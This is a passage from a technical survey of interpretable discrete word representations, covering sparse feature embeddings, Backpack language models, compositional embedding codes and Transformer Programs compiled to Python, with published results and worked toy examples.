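Here c is the weighted centre of the tokens that activate the feature. If a feature responds equally to two tokens, the spread is 0.25 when they are 1 apart and 4 when they are 4 apart. A matching term keeps each token's active features close together, and further terms require every token to have a feature that fits it and every feature to be needed for at least one token. Like SPINE's, the features have no negative values, but nothing forces them to 0 or 1, so they may be readable but are not discrete.

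The test model was a small BERT-style transformer, which learns by filling in masked words. It had two blocks, 256 features per token and a vocabulary of the 2,000 most common words in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. To score the features, the researchers gave the language model Claude Opus 4.7 the ten highest tokens for each one and asked whether all ten shared a category. They also measured how well each feature's top 20 tokens matched the 20 nearest neighbours of some token in an ordinary embedding table. The averages over five training runs were:

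| Embedding | Features Claude accepted, of 256 | Features with over 50% overlap | Accuracy on masked words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | – | – | 52.9% |
| Non-negative only | 0 | 1.0 | 53.3% |
| Non-negative and coherent | 87.6 | 77.4 | 52.4% |

The coherence penalty lowered accuracy by about half a point compared with the ordinary embedding, and it doubled the training time. About a third of the features passed. With non-negative values alone, none passed, although the idea that such values help is common in the literature on sparse vectors.

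The overlap score measures much the same property that the penalty trains, so it is weak independent evidence. Claude's verdicts are more independent but inconsistent. Claude rejected a list from the non-negative model that contained eight place names along with "moving" and "located", which is fair under the rule that all ten must fit. But it accepted "75, 45, 38, 8, 70, 80, 40, 31, 36, 35" as "two-digit numbers", even though 8 has only one digit. Gaukstad and colleagues say that nearly all of the coherent model's features would pass under a looser rule, and they advise taking the counts "with a grain of salt".

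In the run with published feature lists, eight of the accepted features are labeled "Years" and five are labeled "Past action verbs". One year feature responds most to 2009, 2014 and 2008, and another to 1998, 1991 and 1995. They may track different periods, but their lists overlap and the label doesn't distinguish them. A reader can tell what kind of word activates each feature, but not why the model has eight features for years.

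### Several vectors per word

All of these methods give "bank" the same features in every sentence. Backpack language models, from Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, address this by giving each word several vectors and letting the context weight them. The vectors are real-valued, so this is a continuous answer to a problem that a categorical variable handles badly. Each word x has k "sense vectors" C(x)₁ to C(x)ₖ, usually 16, which don't change with context. The output at position i is

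oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

where j runs over the words so far and l over their senses. An ordinary transformer reads the text and computes the weights α, which are never negative. An output matrix then turns oᵢ into a score for each possible next token.

Since the scores are a plain sum, we can multiply a single sense vector by the output matrix to see exactly which next words it favours. These words are the same in every sentence, and only the weight on the vector changes. For the word "science", sense 3 favours "fiction" and "literacy", sense 10 favours "settled", and sense 8 favours "experiments" and "rats". Hewitt and colleagues describe the senses as different aspects of how a word helps to predict other words. They don't correspond to dictionary meanings.

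Their largest model had about the same perplexity as a standard transformer, 20.1 compared with 20.2, but it needed 170 million parameters instead of 124 million. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. The model also did worse on a test of English grammar, scoring 76.3% compared with 81.9%. In shorter training runs of a smaller model, increasing the number of senses per word from one to 16 lowered perplexity from 38.6 to 26.0.

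Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, made the comparison at equal size, about 70 million parameters, and tried different rules for the weights:

| Model | Perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary transformer | 21.09 |
| Backpack, weights may be negative | 23.52 |
| Backpack, original weights | 24.60 |
| Backpack, hard choice | 31.58 |

In the hard version, each sense takes its vector from exactly one word in the context instead of a weighted mixture. This is close to the kind of attention that Transformer Programs use, and here it reduced performance far more than any other restriction. The result comes from one method of training hard choices on a fixed budget, so a better method might narrow the gap.

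Allowing negative weights helps because context can then count against a meaning, whereas the original rule can only lower its weight towards zero. In a financial sentence, the river sense of "bank" got a weight of −0.50. Most of the remaining gap to the transformer comes from the Backpack having six fewer layers, because its sense vectors use up the parameters those layers would need. A transformer without those layers scored 23.38, almost the same as the improved Backpack.

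### What a list of top words leaves open

A list of top words covers only a small part of what a feature responds to. SPINE's target of 0.15 allows a feature to be fully on for 2,250 of the 15,000 training words, and judges in the intrusion test see only four of them. Hewitt and colleagues give the same warning about Backpacks, where every sense scores every word in the vocabulary. *Position* (2025), a paper on using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values match the presence or absence of a single concept. Top words are evidence only of presence. To check absence, a reader would also have to look for words that fit the label but don't activate the feature.

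Even a complete list fits more than one label. "1975, 1976, 1968, 1970" could be years or four-digit numbers. Both descriptions would pass the intrusion test, but they lead to different predictions about how a model will treat "2,400".

The intrusion test doesn't involve running a model, so a feature can pass it and still have no effect on any prediction, either because later layers don't use the feature or because it repeats what other features already provide. Subramanian and colleagues defend the test by noting that many systems end in a layer that multiplies each feature by a weight, so explaining a prediction requires knowing what the heavily weighted features mean. This argument works well for a simple classifier, where a feature's contribution is its weight times its value, but it is weaker for a transformer, where the features pass through many non-linear steps before the final layer.

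Skianis and colleagues measured the effect of one such step by adding a small non-linear network after the Backpack's sum. The network improved perplexity by only 0.43 and made the contributions read off from the senses wrong by about 66%, even though the word lists would look just as convincing as without it.

The alternative, which *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists alongside finding the inputs that most activate a sparse feature, is to change the feature and see what happens. Hewitt and colleagues did this with Backpacks after noticing from the word lists that sense 10 of many job titles, such as "nurse" and "CEO", favoured gendered pronouns. If that reading is right, removing sense 10 should make "he" and "she" more equally likely after those words. They measured how many times more likely the favoured pronoun was than the other, averaged over a set of short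 prompts, so a ratio of 1 would mean no bias. Removing the sense lowered the ratio from 4.34 to 2.88, and choosing the best amount to remove for each job lowered it to 2.16.

The label therefore predicted the direction of the change correctly, but it was incomplete, since more than half of the excess over 1 remained with sense 10 removed. The rest must come from other senses, other words in the prompt, or the weights. A conventional transformer computes those weights, and the word lists don't show how.

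## Compositional codes that reconstruct an existing embedding table

A compositional code gives each token several categorical values and uses them to look up real-valued vectors that together approximate the token's original embedding. Researchers developed these codes mainly to save memory. *Compressing Word Embeddings via Deep Compositional Code Learning* (Shu and Nakayama, 2017) notes that 500-dimensional embeddings for 200,000 words take 100 million parameters, although many of the words are close in meaning. The goal is for "dog" and "dogs" to have codes such as 3-2-4-1 and 3-2-4-2, so that the two words share most of their vectors. If the learned codes followed this pattern, a person could read the last value as "singular" or "plural".

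### Adding one vector from each codebook

Shu and Nakayama use m codebooks, each with k vectors as long as the original embedding. A word w has a code c₁, …, cₘ, and its new embedding is the sum of the vectors that the code selects:

x̂(w) = E₁(c₁) + E₂(c₂) + … + Eₘ(cₘ)

Training looks for the codes and codebooks that minimise the average squared distance to the original embeddings x(w) over a vocabulary of |V| words:

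(1/|V|) Σ_w ‖x̂(w) − x(w)‖²

Every word counts equally, so an error in a rare word costs as much as the same error in "the".

Suppose codebook 1 contains (4, 1) and (1, 2), and codebook 2 contains (0, 0) and (1, 3). Four words could then have these codes:

| Word | Original embedding | Code | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | (4.1, 1) | 1-1 | (4, 1) |
| dogs | (4.9, 4) | 1-2 | (5, 4) |
| bus | (0.9, 2) | 2-1 | (1, 2) |
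| buses | (2.1, 5) | 2-2 | (2, 5) |

Each sum differs from the original by 0.1 in one coordinate, so the average squared error is 0.01. The first value selects the noun, and the second selects singular or plural. Using four codebook vectors for four words doesn't reduce storage, but 16 codebooks of 32 vectors contain only 512 vectors in total and allow 2⁸⁰ combinations.

To find the codes, Shu and Nakayama train an autoencoder with a Gumbel-Softmax layer in the middle. A hidden layer reads the original embedding and produces k positive scores for each codebook. Gumbel-Softmax turns the scores into a nearly one-hot vector, which then selects from the codebook:

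h = tanh(Θx + b)  αᵢ = softplus(Θᵢh + bᵢ)  dᵢ = GumbelSoftmax(log αᵢ)  x̂ = Σᵢ Aᵢᵀdᵢ

The rows of Aᵢ are the vectors of codebook i. Shu and Nakayama kept the temperature at 1 throughout. The encoder can still make the choices nearly discrete by learning larger differences between the scores, which has much the same effect as lowering the temperature. After training, each word gets the highest-scoring value for each codebook, and the encoder is no longer needed.

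### Cutting the vector into slices instead

Product quantization, an older technique for similarity search, cuts each vector into slices and gives each slice its own codebook. It reconstructs the vector by joining the chosen codebook entries end to end instead of adding them. *FastText.zip* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) used it to shrink text classifiers, but had to adapt it because the plain version lost accuracy.

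In the toy example, each slice is one coordinate, and the best two values for both coordinates are 4.5 and 1.5. The four words get the same groupings as before, but the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.51 because making a noun plural changes both coordinates, and separate slices can't represent that as one shared step. But the slices need only four stored numbers, while the summed codebooks need eight.

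Slicing also depends on the embedding table's coordinates, which are largely arbitrary by the rotation argument. Rotating the table would change the slices and probably the codes. Summed codes don't have this problem, because rotating the table and the codebooks together leaves every distance unchanged, so the best codes are the same as before.

### Learning the codes from the task

A code that reconstructs the embedding table well may keep details that the task doesn't need and blur ones that it does. Chen, Min and Sun (2018), in *Learning K-way D-dimensional Discrete Codes for Compact Embedding Representations*, therefore trained the codes with the error on the task itself. They used the straight-through method to train the hard choices. Their main test was next-word prediction on Penn Treebank, a collection of news text with a vocabulary of 10,000, using recurrent networks of three sizes.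 Each word had 32 variables with 32 values. The perplexities were:

| Input | Small | Medium | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary embedding | 114.53 | 83.38 | 78.71 |
| Random codes | 115.79 | 104.12 | 98.38 |
| Codes learned beforehand, then fixed | 107.95 | 84.92 | 80.69 |
| Codes learned from the task alone | 108.50 | 89.03 | 86.41 |
| Codes learned from the task, guided by an embedding table | 107.77 | 83.11 | 77.72 |

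In all three networks, codes learned from the task alone did worse than codes learned beforehand. The best results came from adding a penalty that pulled the composed vectors towards the embedding table of an already trained model, which brings back much of the reconstruction objective.

The row for random codes is the most informative for interpretability. In the small network, random codes did nearly as well as the ordinary embedding, even though their values are meaningless. With 160 bits per word, they almost certainly give every word its own code, and the network can learn codebook vectors that make the codes useful. Random codes hurt the larger networks much more, so sensible groupings do help, but a good score alone is weak evidence that the groupings are sensible.

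Chen, Li and Sun (2019), in *Differentiable Product Quantization for End-to-End Embedding Compression*, learned codes for slices of each word's vector while training the model on its task. During training, the model keeps an ordinary vector for each word and replaces each slice of it with one from that slice's codebook. After training, only the codes and codebooks remain. They report embedding tables 14 to 238 times smaller on ten datasets, with little or no loss in performance. On Penn Treebank, perplexity fell from 83.4 to 83.2.

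### Storage saved and accuracy kept

A summed code needs m log₂ k bits per word, plus the codebooks, whose size doesn't depend on the vocabulary. Shu and Nakayama tested theirs on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They started from 75,102 GloVe vectors of 300 numbers, or 9,600 bits per word:

| Embedding | Bits per word | Total size | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original vectors | 9,600 | 78 MB | 87.18% |
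| Slices, 10 variables with 256 values | 80 | 0.97 MB | 86.21% |
| Slices, 60 variables with 256 values | 480 | 4.52 MB | 87.11% |
| Sums, 8 variables with 64 values | 48 | 0.94 MB | 86.66% |
| Sums, 16 variables with 32 values | 80 | 1.23 MB | 87.37% |
| Sums, 64 variables with 8 values | 192 | 2.23 MB | 88.15% |

At 80 bits per word, sums score more than a point higher than slices, and they match the original vectors' score with 98.4% less storage. Their gain of 0.19 over the original is too small to mean much, since each score has a sampling error of about 0.2 points on 25,000 test reviews. The longest code's gain of almost a point is less likely to be sampling error. Shu and Nakayama suggest that the coarser vectors may act as a regulariser, reducing overfitting.

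The pattern was similar in translation. From German to English, 128-bit codes shrank the embeddings from 35 MB to 1.05 MB and lowered BLEU from 29.45 to 29.04, while 256-bit codes took 2.11 MB and scored 29.56. From English to Japanese, 128-bit codes shrank the embeddings from 274 MB to 2.97 MB and raised BLEU from 37.93 to 38.10.

In these experiments the rest of the network trained from scratch on the reconstructed vectors, so it could adapt to their errors. Prakash, Shashidhar and colleagues (2020), in *Compressing Transformer-Based Semantic Parsing Models using Compositional Code Embeddings*, started from pretrained models, which had less room to adapt. They replaced the embedding tables of BERT and several of its variants with summed codes of 32 variables with 16 values each, then fine-tuned the models, including the codebook vectors, but kept the codes fixed. The tables shrank by 95%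 to 98%. BERT's went from 89 MB to 2 MB, but the whole model shrank by only 21% because most of its weights are outside the table.

The task was to turn a command such as "Turn off the bedroom light" into an intent and its details. An answer counted only if every part was correct:

| Model | SNIPS | ATIS | Facebook TOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, original | 92.29% | 88.13% | 85.01% |
| BERT, codes | 90.71% | 87.35% | 83.34% |
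| ALBERT-base, original | 91.29% | 86.90% | 85.41% |
| ALBERT-base, codes | 89.14% | 87.23% | 84.42% |

SNIPS has only 700 test queries, so BERT's drop there amounts to 11 queries. Facebook TOP has 9,042, which makes its losses of one to two points the most reliable estimate. A loss of that size is measurable but would be modest for most uses.

### Codes for current language models

Newer work leaves the rest of the model frozen, which is a harder test. Gou, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *CARVQ*, combined slices with sums. They cut each embedding into slices of eight numbers and approximated each slice with a sum of two to four codebook vectors, where each codebook encodes the error that the previous one left. A small network then corrects part of the remaining error. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text, with the average number of bits per original number in the column headings:

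| Model | 16 bits (original) | About 2.4 bits | About 1.65 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.81 | 8.43 | 16.34 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6.24 | 6.55 | 7.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.85 | 6.87 | 6.91 |

Rounding each number to two bits instead raised the perplexity of LLaMA-3.2-3B to 154, so the codes preserve more of the information the model uses. But they are no longer short. An embedding in that model has 3,072 numbers, or 384 slices, so the setting in the middle column requires 1,152 discrete values per token. Each group of 1,024 slices also has its own codebooks, so the same value in two groups points to unrelated vectors, and listing the words that share a value would not show what it means.

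*Extreme Compression of Per-Layer Embeddings via Cross-Layer Latent Vector Quantization* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compresses the extra vectors that Gemma 4 E4B, a Google model, stores for every token at each of its 42 layers. These vectors make up 35% of the model's parameters. The method stores one code per token, made of 161 variables that each take one of 256 values. Each value selects four numbers, and each layer converts the resulting 644 numbers into its own vector with a learned linear map and a constant. This shrank the extra vectors from 5.64 GB to 56 MB, and the model kept 97.8% of its average performance on seven benchmarks, compared with 66.3% for product quantization at the same size. With the paper's method, the smaller Gemma 4 E2B kept 89.1%.

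Liu and colleagues achieved part of the improvement by fitting the codes to the vectors' effect on each layer's output instead of to the vectors' stored values. In a controlled comparison with fixed codes, this raised retained performance from 92.8% to 94.7%. However, they left the ordinary input embedding uncompressed, so the model never had to identify a token from its code alone.

### Can a person read the codes?

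Shu and Nakayama print the codes of six words from a version with eight variables of eight values, and at first glance they look promising:

| Word | Code |
| --- | --- |
| dog | 0-7-0-1-7-3-7-0 |
| cat | 7-7-0-1-7-3-7-0 |
| penguin | 0-7-0-1-7-3-6-0 |
| go | 7-7-0-6-4-3-3-0 |
| gone | 7-7-0-6-4-3-3-0 |
| went | 4-0-7-6-4-3-2-0 |

"Dog" and "cat" differ in one value, and so do "dog" and "penguin". The fourth variable is 1 for all the animals and 6 for all the verbs, so a reader might label it "animal or verb". But "go" shares five values with "cat" and only four with "went". "Go" and "gone" collide outright, so nothing in the code marks the participle. (A longer code, with 16 variables of 16 values, does separate them.)

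Entire codes are easier to interpret than single values. In the short version, "basketball", "softball", "nfl", "nascar", "baseball", "defensive", "ncaa", "tackle" and "nba" share one code, and seven North American cities share another. The size of the code space does not explain these collisions. Eight variables with eight values each allow 16.8 million codes, so random assignment would produce about 168 colliding pairs among 75,102 words and would almost never put seven words on one code. The five groups that Shu and Nakayama list as examples already contain 127 pairs. They report that the collisions did no harm in their tasks, because the words had almost the same sentiment or translation.

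Chen, Min and Sun made more words share codes by allowing only 1,296 codes for 10,000 words. Code 3-1-0-4 covers "week" and all seven weekday names, an easily labeled group. Changing the last value to 3 gives "up", "when", "over" and "into", and changing it to 5 gives "by", "were", "after" and "before". The shared prefix 3-1-0 has no obvious meaning, and "year" and "month" have a different code, 3-1-1-1. The codes are more like names for small clusters than descriptions built from separate features.

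Reading the list of words for each value would also be tedious. Each variable has eight values, so the average list has about 9,400 of the 75,102 words in the vocabulary. Value 0 of the first variable covers 31% of the vocabulary, or about 23,000 words.

In *ADE*, Demirci, Aptourachman and Kaya (2026) present inspectability as an advantage of a related method that describes each word as a weighted sum of vectors from a fixed shared set. The set is small enough to look through, but its vectors are unlabelled, and the weights are real-valued, so the description is no longer purely discrete.

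### Why a good reconstruction doesn't fix the meanings

The squared-error objective measures only the final sum, and many different codebooks produce the same sum. The simplest way to change the codebooks without changing the sum is to rename values. If every word with value 1 in some position gets value 2 and vice versa, and the two codebook vectors trade places, no embedding changes. Renaming doesn't affect which words share a value, so it matters little to a reader who relies on word lists. But because the numbering in each position is arbitrary, a 7 in the first position has nothing to do with a 7 in the second.

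Summed codebooks have a further freedom that matters to anyone who tries to interpret the codebook vectors themselves. Any constant vector c can move from one codebook to another:

(E₁(c₁) + c) + (E₂(c₂) − c) = E₁(c₁) + E₂(c₂)

In the toy example, codebook 1 contains (4, 1) and (1, 2), which are the reconstructed embeddings of "dog" and "bus". It looks like a codebook of nouns. Now subtract (1, 2) from both of its vectors and add (1, 2) to both vectors in codebook 2:

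| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codebook 1 | (4, 1) and (1, 2) | (3, −1) and (0, 0) |
| Codebook 2 | (0, 0) and (1, 3) | (1, 2) and (2, 5) |

All four words keep their codes and their embeddings, but codebook 2 now contains the embeddings of "bus" and "buses", and the value that stood for "bus" selects a vector of zeros. Someone who labelled each codebook vector by its nearest word would reach different conclusions before and after the change, and the training objective doesn't determine which are right. Only the differences between vectors in the same codebook are fixed, such as the step from singular to plural, which is (1, 3) in both versions. With 16 codebooks and 300 coordinates, 15 × 300 = 4,500 numbers can change freely in this way.

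Product quantization removes this freedom, because a constant added to one slice can't cancel against another slice, but it depends on arbitrary coordinates. The decoder that Liu and colleagues use restores the freedom and adds more, because the 42 linear maps can undo any invertible change to the four numbers that a variable selects.

The embeddings don't uniquely determine the word lists either. Suppose two codebooks each contain the one-dimensional vectors 0, 1 and 2. A word whose embedding is 2 can be coded as 0 + 2, 1 + 1 or 2 + 0, all with zero error, and each choice puts it on different lists. Exact ties are unlikely with hundreds of real-valued coordinates, but near-ties are probably common because a 128-bit code allows far more combinations than there are words. Random initialization or Gumbel noise may then determine which combination a word gets. To test whether a list is reliable,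 one could learn the codes several times and check whether the same words still end up together.

### A short code with a dense computation behind it

These codes lose information even when the model stays accurate. Prakash and colleagues compared the 20 nearest neighbours of each token in ALBERT's embedding table before and after reconstruction. After 400 passes of code learning, about five of the 20 remained, and the model scored 89.71% on SNIPS. After 1,000 passes, about seven remained, but accuracy was no higher, at 89.14%. Fine-tuning probably repaired some of the damage, and the task may not need fine distinctions between tokens.

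The code length needed depends on the task. Classifying reviews as good or bad took 80 bits per word. For next-word prediction with a frozen LLaMA-3.2-3B, Gou and colleagues needed more than 4,600 bits per token to stay close to the original perplexity. Some of that gap comes from the frozen network and the wider embedding, but next-word prediction also depends more on telling similar words apart.

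None of these models computes directly with the discrete values. Most add or join the selected vectors before the first layer. The compressed Gemma model goes back to a token's code at every layer, but converts it into a dense vector each time before using it. When the vectors are added, a matrix W applied to the sum splits into separate contributions, WE₁(c₁) + … + WEₘ(cₘ), so in principle a table could show what each value adds to a query or a key. But an attention score multiplies a query by a key, so with 32 codebooks it splits into 32 × 32 = 1,024 terms for a single pair of tokens, and this split applies only in the first layer and before any normalisation. Transformer Programs avoid the problem by keeping their variables separate.

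## Transformer Programs: learning categories and computing with them

Friedman and colleagues restrict the weights of a transformer, which they call a Transformer Program, so that its variables stay discrete and separate and each part corresponds to a few lines of code. They train the restricted model and its word categories together by gradient descent, then use a script to convert the result to Python.

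### RASP, a programming language shaped like a transformer

The code follows RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Its "select" operation compares every position in a sequence with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition. Its "aggregate" operation then gives each position the average of the values at the positions it selected. A program can reverse a word by having each position select the position equally far from the other end and take the letter there. Select and aggregate together correspond to an attention head. RASP operations that change each position's value separately correspond to feed-forward layers.

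The Tracr compiler (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, *Tracr*, 2023) turns hand-written RASP programs into transformer weights. Friedman and colleagues wanted to do the reverse and turn trained weights into a program. In 2023 there was no clear way to do this for an arbitrary transformer, so they trained only transformers that could always be translated into programs. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) has since recovered short programs from small, ordinary transformers trained on formal problems.

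RASP's averaging doesn't work for categories. If a position selects two others with the values 10 and 20, "aggregate" returns 15, but no value lies halfway between "noun" and "verb". Tracr therefore requires a head that handles categories to select exactly one position, and Friedman and colleagues adopt the same rule.

### Reading and writing separate variables

The input at each position is a row of one-hot vectors of length k. One vector gives the position in the sequence. For tasks with a small vocabulary, another gives the token. For text, m learned variables replace the token vector, as in the name-finding model, which uses four variables with 32 values each.

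An ordinary attention head can mix every coordinate of the residual stream in its query, but a head in a Transformer Program has a gate that picks out a single variable. The gate π is also one-hot, with one entry for each of the m variables in the stream, and it determines the matrix that reads from the stream:

W = [π₁I; π₂I; …; πₘI]

Here I is the k × k identity matrix, and the semicolons separate stacked blocks. In the earlier example, "dogs" had the code 100 010 100, for noun, plural and animal. With the gate (0, 1, 0), the head reads only 010, or "plural". Each head has three gates, for its query, key and value, so three variable names fully describe what it reads.

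The model also keeps variables separate when it writes. In an ordinary transformer, one head can add 3 to a coordinate and another can subtract 3 from it, leaving no trace of either. Here each head appends its output to the stream as a new variable, and no later layer changes it:

x_new = [x ; h(x)]

The stream therefore gets longer with every layer. The best name-finding model starts with four word variables and one position variable. Each of its two layers adds eight variables from heads and one from a feed-forward layer, for a total of 23. At the end, every token has 736 entries, of which 23 are 1. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads each, a typical size for a language model with several billion parameters, the heads alone would add 1,024 variables.

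Friedman and colleagues use the same k for every variable, including position, which ties the number of word categories to the length of the text. They set k to 32 for sentences of up to 32 words and to 64 for texts of up to 64 words. Using the same k is convenient but not necessary, because the tables described below could have different numbers of rows and columns.

### Attention as a table of matches

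Each head has a predicate matrix, a k × k table of 0s and 1s that gives the key value to look for with each query value. Every row contains exactly one 1. For a variable with the values "singular", "plural" and "neither", it might look like this:

| Query value | Key: singular | Key: plural | Key: neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| singular | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| plural | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| neither | 1 | 0 | 0 |

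If position i has query value a and position j has key value b, their score is the entry in row a and column b. With this matrix, a plural verb scores 1 with every plural word and 0 with all others. Each query value can match only one key value, but two query values can match the same one, as "singular" and "neither" do here.

When several positions have the right key value, the head attends to the nearest one. It multiplies each score by a number that falls from 1 for a neighbouring position to 1/N at a distance of N, where N is the length of the sequence. It multiplies a position's score with itself by 1/N, so that a token doesn't match itself when another match is available.

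If no position matches, the head selects the first position, which holds a start-of-sequence marker. To do this, it adds 1 − maxⱼ Sᵢⱼ to the first position's score, where Sᵢⱼ is the score between positions i and j. The added amount is 1 when every score is 0, and 0 when there is a match.

When each token has its own value, later layers can detect a failed search from the start marker's value, but they may not be able to when tokens share learned categories. In the published name-finding program, the start marker has the same value for one word variable as "Bank", "York" and "Commission", so a head that copies this variable gives the same output when its search fails as when it finds "York".

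Friedman and colleagues considered two more flexible kinds of attention. In preliminary experiments, they let a row contain several 1s and got similar performance, but the programs were harder to understand. They also discuss ranking the key values, so that a head can take its second choice when the first isn't available. They left this out because it makes programs longer. With k = 32, a row with a single match has 32 possibilities and takes 5 bits to specify, while a full ranking has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possibilities and takes about 118 bits.

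*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) adds a version of the ranking anyway. The heads compute both a categorical match and a real-valued score for each pair of positions, and a small network sets how much weight each gets. This makes the heads more flexible, but a reader can no longer be sure from the predicate matrix alone which position a head will select.

### Lookup tables and the final classifier

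A feed-forward layer in a Transformer Program reads two variables and writes one. During training it is a small network with one hidden layer, and the largest of its k outputs determines the value of the new variable. After training, a script runs the network on all k² possible inputs and records the results in a table, which replaces the network's weights. With k = 32, reading three variables instead of two would enlarge the table from 1,024 entries to 32,768, which is probably too many for a person to check.

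The framework also has heads that count matches instead of copying a value, and lookup tables that take the counts as input. The name-finding model uses only categorical variables.

The last step is not discrete. A linear classifier gives each possible answer c a score by adding one real-valued weight for each variable:

score(c) = b(c) + w₁(c, v₁) + w₂(c, v₂) + … + wₙ(c, vₙ)

Here v₁ to vₙ are the values of the n variables at that position, and b(c) is a constant. In a slide presentation, Friedman and colleagues describe the model as a "discrete feature extractor" followed by a "continuous feature classifier". The name-finding task has nine labels, so with 736 entries per token the classifier has 6,624 weights. That is a lot to read, but we can explain any single score exactly by listing the 23 weights that went into it. For tasks that label a whole text, the model averages the final vectors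 of all tokens before applying the classifier. An entry of 0.25 then means a quarter of the tokens have that value.

### Completing "a1b2b2a" with two heads

Friedman and colleagues illustrate the design with a small task. The input alternates between letters and numbers and ends with a letter. If that letter appeared earlier, the model should output the number that followed it, and otherwise it should output "unknown". The correct output for "a1b2b2a" is 1.

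The model has two layers with one head each and no feed-forward layers. It starts with two variables, token and position, each with ten values. The causal mask lets each position use only earlier positions. After training, the heads work as follows:

1. The first head reads position as both query and key, and token as the value. Its predicate matrix matches position 2 with position 1, position 3 with position 2, and so on. It therefore copies the previous token.
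2. The second head reads the token as the query, the first head's output as the key, and the token as the value. It matches "a" with "a", "b" with "b", and so on. At a letter, it therefore finds an earlier position whose previous token was the same letter, and copies the number there.

| Position | Token | First head copies | Second head copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | start | start | start |
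| 1 | a | start | start |
| 2 | 1 | a | start |
| 3 | b | 1 | start |
| 4 | 2 | b | start |
| 5 | b | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | b | start |
| 7 | a | 2 | **1** |

At position 7, the second head searches for an earlier position where the first head wrote "a". The only match is position 2, which holds the token 1, so the head copies 1 and the classifier maps it to the answer. At position 3, the letter "b" is new, so the head finds no match and copies the start marker, which the classifier can map to "unknown".

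In this task a letter always has the same number within a sequence, so it doesn't matter which earlier occurrence the head finds. If the input were "a1a2a", the tie-breaking rule would make the head select the nearer one and output 2.

The model from the best of five training runs was correct on every held-out sequence. Elhage and colleagues had already found the same two-step pattern, called an induction head, in ordinary transformers. In the Transformer Program, a reader can see the pattern directly in the two predicate matrices.

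The matrices also show that the first head in the published program does not always copy the previous token, because it matches position 9 with position 0 instead of position 8. This does no harm, since the last position, 9, always holds a letter and the second head never needs the token before it. But the same program would fail on a longer input, where later letters might depend on a correct entry for position 9.

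Even a model this small has many possible programs. There are 2³ = 8 ways to choose the first head's three variables and 10¹⁰ ways to fill in its predicate matrix, for a total of 80 billion combinations. The second head has a third variable available, so it has 27 × 10¹⁰ combinations. Trying them all isn't practical, so Friedman and colleagues use gradient descent.

### Learning the word categories

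In the letter task, each token has its own value from the start. For text, the model has to learn which words should share a value. With four variables that can each take 32 values, it stores 128 scores for each word, or 1.28 million for a vocabulary of 10,000. An ordinary embedding table of width 128 is the same size. After training, only the highest-scoring value of each variable matters, which leaves four discrete choices per word, or 40,000 in total.

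Each training step uses Gumbel-Softmax to draw a nearly one-hot vector for every choice in the model, including the values of each word, the gates, and the rows of each predicate matrix. In effect, each step samples one random program and shifts the probabilities towards choices that would have lowered its error. Suppose the model gives "Paris" value 4 with probability 0.6 and value 9 with probability 0.4, and most city names already have value 9. If the classifier associates value 9 with places, training on sentences about Paris raises the score for value 9.

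This kind of training can be slow to start. A category is useful only if a head, a lookup table or the classifier treats it differently from the others, and those parts can't learn to do that until words that belong together share a value. To help, Friedman and colleagues initialize the word scores with GloVe vectors, which are public 300-number word vectors based on counts of which words occur together.

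The paper doesn't describe how it converts a 300-number GloVe vector into 128 scores. The simplest method would be to multiply the vector by a matrix M with 300 rows and 128 columns. The starting scores of two words with GloVe vectors g and g′ would then differ by (g − g′)M, which is small when g and g′ are close. Such words would therefore tend to share values before any training on the task, even if M were random.

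If "France" and "Spain" share a value, it may be because treating them alike helps the model find names, or because they were similar in GloVe and separating them wouldn't have helped. Rare words probably stay closest to their initial GloVe values, since they appear in few training sentences. Friedman and colleagues don't report a comparison without GloVe, so we can't tell how much of the grouping comes from the task.

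### What the temperature schedule does

The temperature falls from 3.0 to 0.01 by the same factor at every step, reaching 1 after about 19% of training and 0.1 after about 60%. For the last 40% of training, the temperature is so low that most draws give almost no gradient and a few give a very large one.

A low temperature makes each draw nearly one-hot, but different draws can still select different values. If "Paris" has value 4 with probability 0.6 and value 9 with probability 0.4, then even at a temperature of 0.01, about 40% of the draws select 9 almost entirely. The final program always uses 4. The draws consistently match the final program only if training also pushes the probability of one value close to 1.

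Small amounts of uncertainty add up across a sentence. A 30-word sentence depends on 120 word choices. If the top value of each has a probability of 0.99 and the draws are independent, all 120 draws match the final program only 30% of the time. The gates and predicate matrices lower this probability further. If accuracy dropped sharply when the choices were hardened, it would mean training had optimized something other than the final program.

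Lai-Dang and colleagues argue that Gumbel-Softmax often gets stuck in poor solutions. As the temperature falls, they gradually replace the softmax with sparsemax, which returns the closest valid list of probabilities to the scores and can set some of them to exactly zero. For the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0, without noise, the two compare as follows:

| Temperature | Softmax | Sparsemax |
| --- | --- | --- |
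| 3 | 0.448, 0.321, 0.230 | 0.667, 0.333, 0 |
| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1, 0, 0 |

Sparsemax produces a hard choice at a much higher temperature. The evidence that it leads to better programs is mixed. On the task of ordering letters by frequency, switching to sparsemax alone made the program 31% shorter but lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 73.6%. The full method, which also changes the attention heads, reached 80.8%.

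### Turning the result into Python

After training, a script picks the most probable option for every choice. The model treats the choices as independent, so this also gives the most probable program as a whole. Each head becomes a function that takes a query value and a key value and returns whether they match. In simplified form, the second head of the letter program is:

```
def second_head_matches(query, key):
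    if query == "a": return key == "a"
    if query == "b": return key == "b"
    if query == "c": return key == "c"
    if query == "d": return key == "d"
    return False
```

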